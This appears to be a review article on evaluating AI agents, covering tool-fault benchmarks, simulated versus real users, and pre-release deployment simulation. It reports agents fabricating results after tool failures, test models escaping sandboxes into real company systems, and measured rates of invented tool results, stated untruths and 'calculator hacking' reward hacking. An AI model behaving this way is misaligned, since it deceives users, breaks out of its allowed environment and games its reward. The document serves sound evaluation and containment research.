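(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars

Xu and colleagues deleted the figure 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation. The figure still appeared twice in the slides, and the simulated user would have supplied it if asked. The agent didn't check the slides or ask the user. Instead, it multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported 2,097 million, which is the purchase price rather than the value gained.

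#### False descriptions, extra cost and unnoticed errors

Xu and colleagues compared different edits to the tool list on a single model, Hunyuan-3-High. Rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. One rewrite falsely described a file reader as able to open only certain file types. The tool still worked, so no error message revealed the mistake, whereas calling a missing tool produces an error immediately. The samples were small. The 21.1-point drop on 19 rewritten descriptions equals a net loss of four tasks, and the 5.3-point drop on 19 removed tools equals a loss of one.

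With altered inputs, Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs also used 73% more tokens on average than its successful clean runs, and it completed 44% fewer tasks per million tokens. The median barely changed, because most successful runs used about as many tokens as before, while a few repeated steps and used far more. For an organization that pays by the token, the average matters for the monthly bill, and a limit on the number of steps would contain the worst cases.

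To see whether agents notice that something is wrong, Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the clean version. In 27 of them, the agent never wrote in its reasoning that a value or conclusion might be mistaken. In two, it briefly expressed doubt. In the remaining run, it stated the problem but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. In all 30 runs, the agent never raised the possibility that the instructions, context or tool information had been altered. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and carry it through to the final answer.

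This audit covers only failures by the model with the largest loss on APEX-Agents. It excludes successful runs, so it can't show how often agents notice a fault and recover. Some of the 30 failures may also reflect ordinary variation between runs.

#### What 25 tasks can establish

The averages are more trustworthy than the figures for individual models. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max have the same altered score on Toolathlon, 7.1, but losses of 55.6% and 40.8%. The losses differ only because the clean scores were 16 and 12, a gap of one task out of 25, and each task was attempted once. Repeating the clean runs would have added little work to the 300 altered runs and given each model a more reliable baseline.

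The choice of tasks may matter too, because Xu and colleagues kept only the 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks for which all the runs finished within their computing budget. Tasks that take very long or send agents into loops were probably more likely to drop out. The study also used one harness and made only one change at a time, whereas in a real shop a stale policy and a slow payment service can easily occur together.

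### ToolRobustBench, AgentNoiseBench and ToolMaze

Other benchmarks are less realistic but offer more control or larger samples. ToolRobustBench reduces the job to a single tool call so that researchers can trace a failure to choosing the tool, filling in its inputs or interpreting its output. Its tools run locally and always give the same output for the same input. Zheng and colleagues tested seven models on 48 basic tasks, each with 14 kinds of change at three strengths, and collected 15,456 results.

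| Condition | Average success |
|---|---|
| No change | 97.9% |
| Altered tool names and descriptions | 91.8% |
| Indirect, incomplete or contradictory requests | 77.3% |
| Faults while the tool runs | 68.8% |
| Altered tool output | 45.5% |

The success rate was lowest, at 14.2%, when evidence was missing from the tool's output, though the solvability audit showed that some of this loss was due to the test itself. In most cases, two faults together did more harm than either alone. Across five moderate pairings, the success rate averaged 44.8%, compared with 62.1% for the more harmful fault in each pair alone.

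Knowing where a failure starts makes it easier to fix. When GPT-5.4 mini struggled with obscure tool names, adding a clear alternative name raised its success from 21 of 30 tasks to all 30. On 30 tasks with unclear requests, Zheng and colleagues told the model to reason step by step about the inputs, but the number it solved stayed at 21. Most of those failures began earlier, when the model chose the wrong tool.

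*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates faults found in records of real conversations between users and agents. Faults on the user's side include ambiguity, contradiction and changes of subject, and those on the tools' side include failed calls, incomplete replies and false information. A language model writes the faults into customer-service and search tasks. Wang and colleagues adjusted that model's instructions to lower the performance of one strong agent, built on OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They then used the same instructions to test every agent.

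Scores fell by an average of 20.8% across 24 models. Tool faults lowered them more than user faults did. On customer-service tasks, for example, GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 72% with difficult users and to 61% with faulty tools. Faults in the middle of a task did more harm than those near the start or end, possibly because by then the agent has settled on a plan and still has many steps left in which to build on the mistake. Wang and colleagues tuned the faults to cause damage, so the 20.8% isn't an estimate of losses in ordinary use.

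ToolMaze separates announced from silent faults and temporary from permanent ones. Zhu and colleagues ran nine models on 400 tasks, once without faults and once under each of the four combinations. Some tasks have only one route to the result, while others have several, so that an agent can replace a failed tool. The recovery rate is the share of agents meeting a fault that retry successfully, find another route or correctly stop. When the prompt warned that tools might fail, the average rates were as follows:

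| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

On average, silent faults lowered recovery by 37 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks without faults, 49% with temporary announced faults and 6% with temporary silent ones. The warning, a general instruction to be suspicious, raised completion to 75.5% with the announced faults but only to 28% with the silent ones.

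Larger models were better at the tasks but only slightly better at recovering. Among the six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with gains of about 18 percentage points in ordinary success and 5 in recovery. These models came from several developers and differed in much more than size, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

### Why the Princeton agents lost so little

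In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues caused connection, authentication and tool-calling errors with a probability of 0.2, and most agents scored near the maximum for fault robustness. These agents did about as well when field names and date formats changed. The large losses in the other benchmarks seem to contradict these results.

One explanation is that an error message prompts the agent to recover, while wrong information without one does not. The Princeton study describes its faults as timeouts, error responses and malformed replies, most of which an agent can see. ToolMaze supports the explanation best because it compares announced and silent faults on the same tasks. The results for false tool descriptions in *AgentPerturb* are also consistent with it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which measures fault detection and recovery separately, also finds silent failures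 the hardest.

In two results, however, announced faults did more harm than silent ones. In *AgentNoiseBench*, failed calls did more damage than any other kind of tool fault, including false or misleading output. Chen and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen3-4B, passed 6% to 15% of tasks with announced faults and 21% to 34% with silent ones.

The design of the faults probably explains much of the small model's result. An announced fault in *BENCH2ROBUST* prevents the action, so the refund does not happen unless the agent tries again. A silent fault changes only the reply, so the refund goes through even if the agent reads a wrong amount, and a grading program that checks the final database will often count the task as solved. The same silent fault in an earlier look-up could lead to a wrong payment if the agent acts on the wrong information.

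Fault rates matter as well. Suppose a task needs ten tool calls, each attempt fails independently with probability f, and the agent tries every failed call once more. The chance of getting through all ten is

(1 − f²)¹⁰

which is about 66% when f is 0.2 and 17% when it is 0.4. If the agent allows itself two more tries per call, the figures rise to 92% and 52%. Chen and colleagues used a rate of 0.4 by default, twice the Princeton figure, and also measured lower ones. Qwen3-4B passed about 64% of the tasks without faults. With faults on 40% of calls it passed 22%, with 20% it passed 35%, and with 5% it passed 53%.

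Even at 20%, though, Qwen3-4B kept only a little over half of its clean success rate, so the fault rate can't explain the whole difference, and the model matters too. At the 40% rate, MiniMax-M2.5 fell only from 65% to 56% on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, while Qwen3-4B fell from 56% to 16%. A strong model that keeps trying can get past most temporary errors, which fits the Princeton result. Persistent errors are harder to get past, as the 38% recovery rate in ToolMaze shows.

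Finally, the benchmarks define success differently. In the running-fault tests of *ToolRobustBench*, the agent has to classify the fault, judge whether a retry makes sense and state the right result. It can't simply call the tool again, which is how an ordinary agent would usually recover. *AgentNoiseBench* fails an agent that reaches the right outcome through a faulty step, while the Princeton study requires only the right outcome. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* warns against comparing such results across studies, since the tasks, faults and definitions differ.

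The distinction between announced and silent faults therefore explains part of the conflict. This explanation is strongest when the announced error goes away on a retry and the silent one corrupts information that a later decision depends on. The Princeton result is credible for the faults it covers, which Rabanser and colleagues say are only a subset of those agents meet in practice. A shop would learn little from a single robustness score that mixes timeouts with outdated policies. It should report results for each kind of fault separately and take the fault rates from its own tool logs.

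What the agent tells the customer after a fault also matters. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs with faults, but in 6% to 26% of these runs they confidently gave an answer they had never obtained. The kind of fault affected the outcome more than the choice of model. Using a second model to check the agent's claims against the tools' actual output reduced these fabricated answers. In the shop, an assistant that says "I could not reach the payment service" has failed the task, but the customer knows to try again, whereas a customer who is told about a refund that never happened is left waiting for it.

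### Realism and containment

How realistic simulated faults are depends on the people who design them. Testers can instead use live services, which fail on their own. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) contrasts injected faults with MCP-Atlas, a benchmark whose agents call servers in real use and run into their actual rate limits and mismatched data formats. But live services change from day to day, which makes it hard to compare two versions of an agent fairly, and any action the agent takes has real effects.

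At the other extreme, a test can be almost completely self-contained. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) answers every tool call from stored files, with no running services. Agents fill gaps in timetables, shopping lists and similar plans. The method is fast and repeatable, and it avoids the simulated users and websites that took 34% to 41% of the running time in two other benchmarks. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a small grid game in which the agent sees only part of the map, some of what it sees is wrong, and the rules change as it plays. GPT-5.2 won 48% of games on the smallest grid and 26% on the largest. Testers can vary one difficulty at a time in such a game, but success in it is little evidence that an agent can handle practical tasks such as refunds.

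Many useful tests fall between pure simulation and the real world. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* uses a real file system, a real database and a web server that runs on the test machine, inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from everything else. Developers can also build simulated tools from logs of real use. The more a test resembles the real world, the more its safety depends on the sandbox staying isolated.

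In 2026, the separation between test environments and real systems failed several times. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that everything around them was simulated, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

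These tests measured hacking ability, so the models attempted far more dangerous actions than a refund assistant would, but the same design error can occur in any test. The instructions described a closed environment that the network settings did not provide. The models were told that everything was simulated, which was false information without an error message, much like the wrong descriptions in *AgentPerturb*. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

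Better judgement by the model would have helped, but containment can't depend on it, because the test is partly meant to find out whether the model's judgement is good. The network should block outside connections by default. Before each run, a program inside the environment can try to reach an outside address, and the test should begin only if the attempt fails. Invented accounts and credentials limit the damage if the block fails, and an alarm on outgoing traffic lets someone stop the run.

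The shop needs the same precautions for its own fault tests. If an engineer copies the live settings into the test environment by mistake, the refund tool will send real money, and retries after the injected timeouts could send it twice.

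## Simulated users compared with real people

To test the refund assistant, developers also need a customer, and they usually use a simulated user, a language model that plays a person talking to the assistant. The simulated user's messages determine what information the assistant gets and when, so if they differ from what real customers write, the test can make the assistant look better or worse than it is.

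### How a simulated user works

For each task, the developer gives the simulated user a private instruction with a goal, some facts and often a manner of speaking. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from τ-bench. The customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size, backlit keyboard with such switches, he wants to exchange only the thermostat. The instruction also gives his postcode and order number and describes him as detail-oriented. The agent cannot see the instruction and has to ask for the details it needs.

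Software passes messages between the two models until the simulated user sends a stop signal. A program then compares the shop's database with the expected final state and checks that the agent's replies contain the information the customer wanted. The simulated user's opinion of the service does not affect the result.

Testing with people is slow and expensive. Participants in the study by Seshadri and colleagues needed 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study from Amazon, puts the cost of simulating and grading a conversation at a few cents, so a team can afford to test every change to a prompt or tool. Simulated users can also make the same request to ten versions of an assistant, while a person already knows how a task goes after doing it once.

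### 451 people and 31 simulators on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same parts with the same agent, which was built on GPT-5.2.

The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, as the figures for GPT-4o show:

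| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite expressions such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of doubt such as "maybe" | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggesting a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the real person playing the customer typed only a name and postcode, got an error, tried again with a user ID, and was later unsure which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, explained in full sentences what the customer knew and had forgotten, and finished in three turns.

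Cooperative customers make the agent's job easier. The agent solved 63.6% of tasks with real people. It solved more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

#### The User-Sim Index

To compare simulators, Zhou, Sun and colleagues averaged six scores into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four scores cover behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives and how early, how the customer handles uncertainty, and how the customer reacts to errors. Each of these averages several measures, such as the share of polite messages. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

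similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this is 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. For the fifth score, the team sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, measured the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers at each level, and subtracted the average gap from 100. The sixth score compares the ratings that models and people gave the same conversations.

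The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while comparing one group of people with another gave 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, but the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

Because the index is a single average, it can lead a developer to choose the wrong simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, far below DeepSeek-V3.1, but its average gap in success rates was smaller, at 8.1 percentage points compared with 11.9. The gap between groups of people was also 8.1 points. A team that mainly wants to predict success rates would therefore do better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

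#### Generous ratings

The models also rated the agent higher than people did. On a three-step scale of how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 steps higher on average. Its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

People's judgement of success is a weak substitute for checking the database. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check. Zhou, Sun and colleagues see this as a shortcoming of the check, and some of τ-bench's tasks do have wrong answer keys. But a customer who can't see the database may also believe an agent that wrongly reports a completed refund. When Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 conversations, a good rating did not indicate success. Of the conversations rated satisfactory, 57.5%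 had failed the task, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample.

### Four countries and two American dialects

Seshadri and colleagues first tested how much the choice of simulator affects the results. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that switched simulators between two tests could mistake this 9-point difference for an improvement in its agent.

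To compare simulated users with real people, researchers first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the user. They then chose three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%, 18 in all, and participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four. The simulations underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with simulated users, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in 60% of simulated runs.

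The way the researchers chose the tasks explains part of this pattern. If the agent solves a task 20% of the time, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the 0% group. Any error in that group must be an underestimate. Chance selection explains the 21-point overestimate in the 60% group less convincingly, but that group has only three tasks, so one unusual task could change the result considerably.

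The comparison between groups of people is more dependable, because every group faced the same tasks and the same simulated results. The mismatch in this table is the average gap, in percentage points, between success rates with people and with simulated users across the six levels of difficulty:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
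| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Among participants under 35, simulated users were the worst stand-ins for people in India and for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. In the United States, the gap in success rates grew with age, reaching almost 19 percentage points among people over 55, though that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Differences in success between countries were small and could be due to chance.

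The dialect gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. But all the standard-dialect speakers they recruited were White and all the speakers of the other dialect were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Whatever the cause, a shop that tested only with simulated users would not have found that its assistant served some customers worse.

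### Whether simulated users are too easy

One study found that simulators mostly inflate success and *Lost in Simulation* found errors in both directions, but their average results conflict much less. Over its 18 tasks, *Lost in Simulation* reported that the agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated users and 45.2% with Americans, so simulation overstated success overall there too. An overall success rate hides underestimates on hard tasks if overestimates elsewhere are larger.

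The size of the overestimate also depends on who the real users are. The agent averaged 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English, practically the same as with simulated users. The average overestimate for Americans came from the speakers of African American Vernacular English. The studies also used different agents and mixes of tasks, so the shop can't correct its simulated results by subtracting a fixed number of points.

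Both studies may also underestimate how well an agent would do with real customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people, and 40% of those with simulated users, to the user alone. Some participants probably misread their instructions or skipped part of them. Real customers can also be vague or make mistakes, but they know what they want. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by using a language model to screen out poor role-playing.

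Role-players also have no reason to lose interest. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, avoided this limitation by using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a simulator each conversation up to a certain point, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that with the real one. The simulator's messages closely matched those of eventual buyers. Among people who did not buy, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones, and 21.9% of the real messages weighed up the offer, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones.

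Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient reduced the average error to about a fifth. But it also made the simulated buyers too reluctant, so the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. Refunds differ from sales because the customer wants the money, but some customers will still give up after the third request for an order number. The shop can't learn how many from simulated users that stop only when they have reached their goal.

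### Simulated patients in the Oxford study

The consequences are more serious when people use a chatbot to decide whether they need a doctor. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had 1,298 people in the United Kingdom work through medical scenarios as if they were the patient. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, who used whatever they normally would, usually a web search.

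They also gave the models the complete scenarios directly, and ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but people often left it out of their final answers.

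The simulated patients mostly avoided these difficulties. GPT-4o, which played them, was told to use simple language and act as if it had no medical knowledge, but it still had the whole scenario in its context and could read the chatbot's advice as easily as any other text. The simulated patients were also unnaturally uniform. When choosing a course of action, they succeeded in either all ten attempts or none for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

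An overly optimistic simulator could still be useful if it had trouble with the same scenarios as people. For the course of action, people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two scores. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model. The participants used models from 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence of how today's chatbots would perform. A better model might ask more useful questions, but a developer would need to test it with people to find out whether they answer those questions and follow its advice.

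### Attempts to make simulators more lifelike

Zhou, Sun and colleagues had mixed results when they told a simulator to behave more like a person. They instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

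When Seshadri and colleagues prompted their simulator to be less polite, the mismatch shrank for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but grew for Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and home city reduced the mismatch for India by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenya by 8.6, so such details evidently cannot replace data on how people in each place use the system.

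Simulated users that converse more naturally can still produce less accurate results. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human τ-bench conversations, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite playing the customer and no added personality, the simulated success rate was off by 21 points. With the personality method rated most natural, it was off by 34 points. The paper's method, which learns from real conversations, reduced the error to 12 points, but it did no better than the plain simulator when GPT-5.4 Mini played the customer.

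Training a simulator on real users' messages is more promising, though the evidence is mixed. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, says that assistants do considerably worse with these simulators, and that this exposes weaknesses that cooperative simulators miss. But a lower success rate can also mean that the simulator imitates users poorly. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the agent did worse with all four specialized simulators than with people, and one simulator sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

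In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants against different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. An assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model as the simulator won 51% of comparisons against the original assistant, which is no clear improvement. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real messages won 58%.

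### Simulation as a first filter

Even an unrealistic simulated customer can expose an assistant that fails to verify identities or calls the wrong tool, so simulation can help developers discard bad versions cheaply. Bodhwani and colleagues tested this with 25 agent configurations, using a language model to grade about 3,700 simulated conversations. The grader's ranking had a 0.94 correlation with the ranking by verified task success. However, when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the grader ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for pairs with much larger gaps.

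These figures support the grader more than the simulated users, because the verified successes also came from simulated conversations. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared rankings of nine agents from simulated users with rankings from real users' reactions in about 1,000 sessions per agent. The best of six simulators had a rank agreement of 0.67, which means it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did. Another, built on Claude Sonnet 5, had 0.44, or about 26 pairs. This level of agreement is good enough for a first selection of agents but not for choosing between the last two.

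#### What to check against real people

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues recommend checking whether a simulator ranks agents as real users do, whether its simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each simulated user keeps to the goals and requirements of the person it represents. None of their six simulators was best on all three checks. In one example, a user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files and another only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

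They also planted ten defects in simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. The behavioural part of the index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none, and three other sets of measures detected five or six each. The team's own set detected all ten, but the team had also designed the defects. This set was much weaker at telling individual defective conversations from sound ones. Its best measure, when set strictly enough to reject 95% of the defective conversations, also rejected 90% of the sound ones.

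For the refund assistant, the team could run ten candidate versions against two or three different simulators and drop those that do clearly worse with all of them. Real people would then test the remaining two or three on a smaller set of easy and hard requests, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues advise. The testers should include the groups the shop serves, and some should bring refund requests of their own. The team would compare the real and simulated results on the ranking of the versions, the success rate for each group and the causes of failure. It can't check the simulator against conversations used to improve it, because the simulator may have learned to imitate them. The team could also replay real customers' conversations to get authentic messages without recruiting anyone.

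Tests with people have limited precision too. If two versions each succeed about 65% of the time and each handles 200 independent conversations, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(2 × 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.048

or almost 5 percentage points. A 3-point advantage in such a test could easily be chance, so the shop would need many more conversations to tell which version is better.

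## Replaying real conversations before release

A shop that already uses a refund assistant can test the next version on recorded conversations with real customers instead of invented ones. It can cut each conversation off after a customer's message and have the new version write the next reply. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls this method deployment simulation and uses it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release.

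Suppose a customer wrote that her kettle arrived broken, the assistant asked for the order number, and she sent half of it. The replay gives the new version of the assistant those three messages and leaves out the rest of the conversation. The new version might ask for the missing digits, search by her email address, or guess. The replay stops after that reply because the customer can't respond to it.

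### From sampled conversations to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide the method into five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
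3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the team was not yet tracking.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions for an automated grader, a language model that checks replies for one kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

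Random sampling makes a forecast possible. If 30 of 100,000 replayed replies contain an invented tool result, the forecast is 30 per 100,000. Hand-built fault tests can't provide such a figure. The graders have to stay frozen, or a gap between forecast and outcome might come from a changed grader. A frozen grader can still be inaccurate, and one that misses half of all invented results will do so both before and after release.

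The candidate writes only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. The sample includes messages from late in conversations, but the old model wrote the earlier replies. If the shop's new version tends to misread a request in its first reply and then build on the mistake, the replay will show the misreading but not the wrong refund four messages later.

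Long tasks leave more room for such failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running work. The model failed in new ways that existing pre-release tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

### A test on 1.3 million conversations

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, eleven of which concern harmful content or conversations, such as harassment or encouraging delusions. The other nine include inventing tool results and claiming to work in the background.

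The sample covers only part of ChatGPT's use. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It also left out business accounts, temporary chats and every conversation with an attached file. A similar filter at the shop would remove every conversation in which a customer sent a photograph of a broken kettle, so the forecast would not apply to those conversations.

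The team compared the replay with OpenAI's existing test of deliberately difficult prompts, which consists of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers nine of the content categories, so across three changes of model there were 27 cases in which both methods could predict whether a rate would rise or fall. The replay predicted the right direction in 20 of them and the difficult prompts in 16. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was right in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7.

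Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concern extremist content. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change in these three cases, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. This is a real weakness in the test, since prompts that every model passes can't detect a change. But in the other 10 cases, the replay was right in 9 and the difficult prompts in 7, a difference of only two, and all 13 cases come from three releases.

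The replay also forecasts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger, as a selection of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 shows:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
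|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

### The assumption of no change

The simplest forecast is that every rate will stay the same as with the previous model. Williams and colleagues predicted that the replay would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4. It did so in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

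The score measures how surprising the outcome is under each forecast. If graders flag K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, then

loss = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

A lower loss is better. Common kinds of misbehaviour affect the average most, because the same proportional error adds more to the loss when K is large. The replay's total loss over all categories was 65 hundred-thousandths higher than that of the no-change assumption. In the same units, presenting untrue information as true added 100 to the difference and calculator hacking added 57, while invented tool results reduced it by 97. The overall result therefore depends heavily on a few categories, and the replay would have had the lower total loss if untrue information had been left out.

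The replay's forecast was closer to the actual rate than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours the replay, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much. Still, an assumption of no change can never warn of a change. The rate of invented tool results more than tripled with GPT-5.4, and the replay forecast this almost exactly. A shop could start from last month's rates and, where the replay differs greatly from them, read those conversations before release.

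Williams and colleagues registered their first predictions on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published forecasts are the later ones, so the outcomes could not have influenced them, but these forecasts were not available when OpenAI decided to release the model.

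After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its comparison figures. One was a typing error that put 74 instead of 267.7 for the rate at which GPT-5.2 presented untrue information as true. Correcting it changed the replay's average from slightly better than the no-change assumption to slightly worse. The other mistake had made the difficult prompts look less accurate than they were. After the correction, the replay still forecast rates better than the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the data.

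### Calculator hacking and the largest miss

The team uses the term "calculator hacking" for a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The result may be right, but a user who sees a search may think the answer comes from a source. OpenAI classes the behavior as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its developers wanted.

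For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the graders later found 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of

35.2 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 21

For every million replies, the replay predicted 17 cases, but the actual number was 352. The previous model's rate was 110 per million, so assuming no change would have been closer, too low by a factor of 3.2. A team relying on the replay would have expected the problem to fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

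A forecast can go wrong because the imitation environment differs from the real product or because people use the new model differently. To separate these causes, the team ran a second replay after release, with GPT-5.4 answering messages from its own real conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

observed ÷ forecast = (observed ÷ second replay) × (second replay ÷ forecast)

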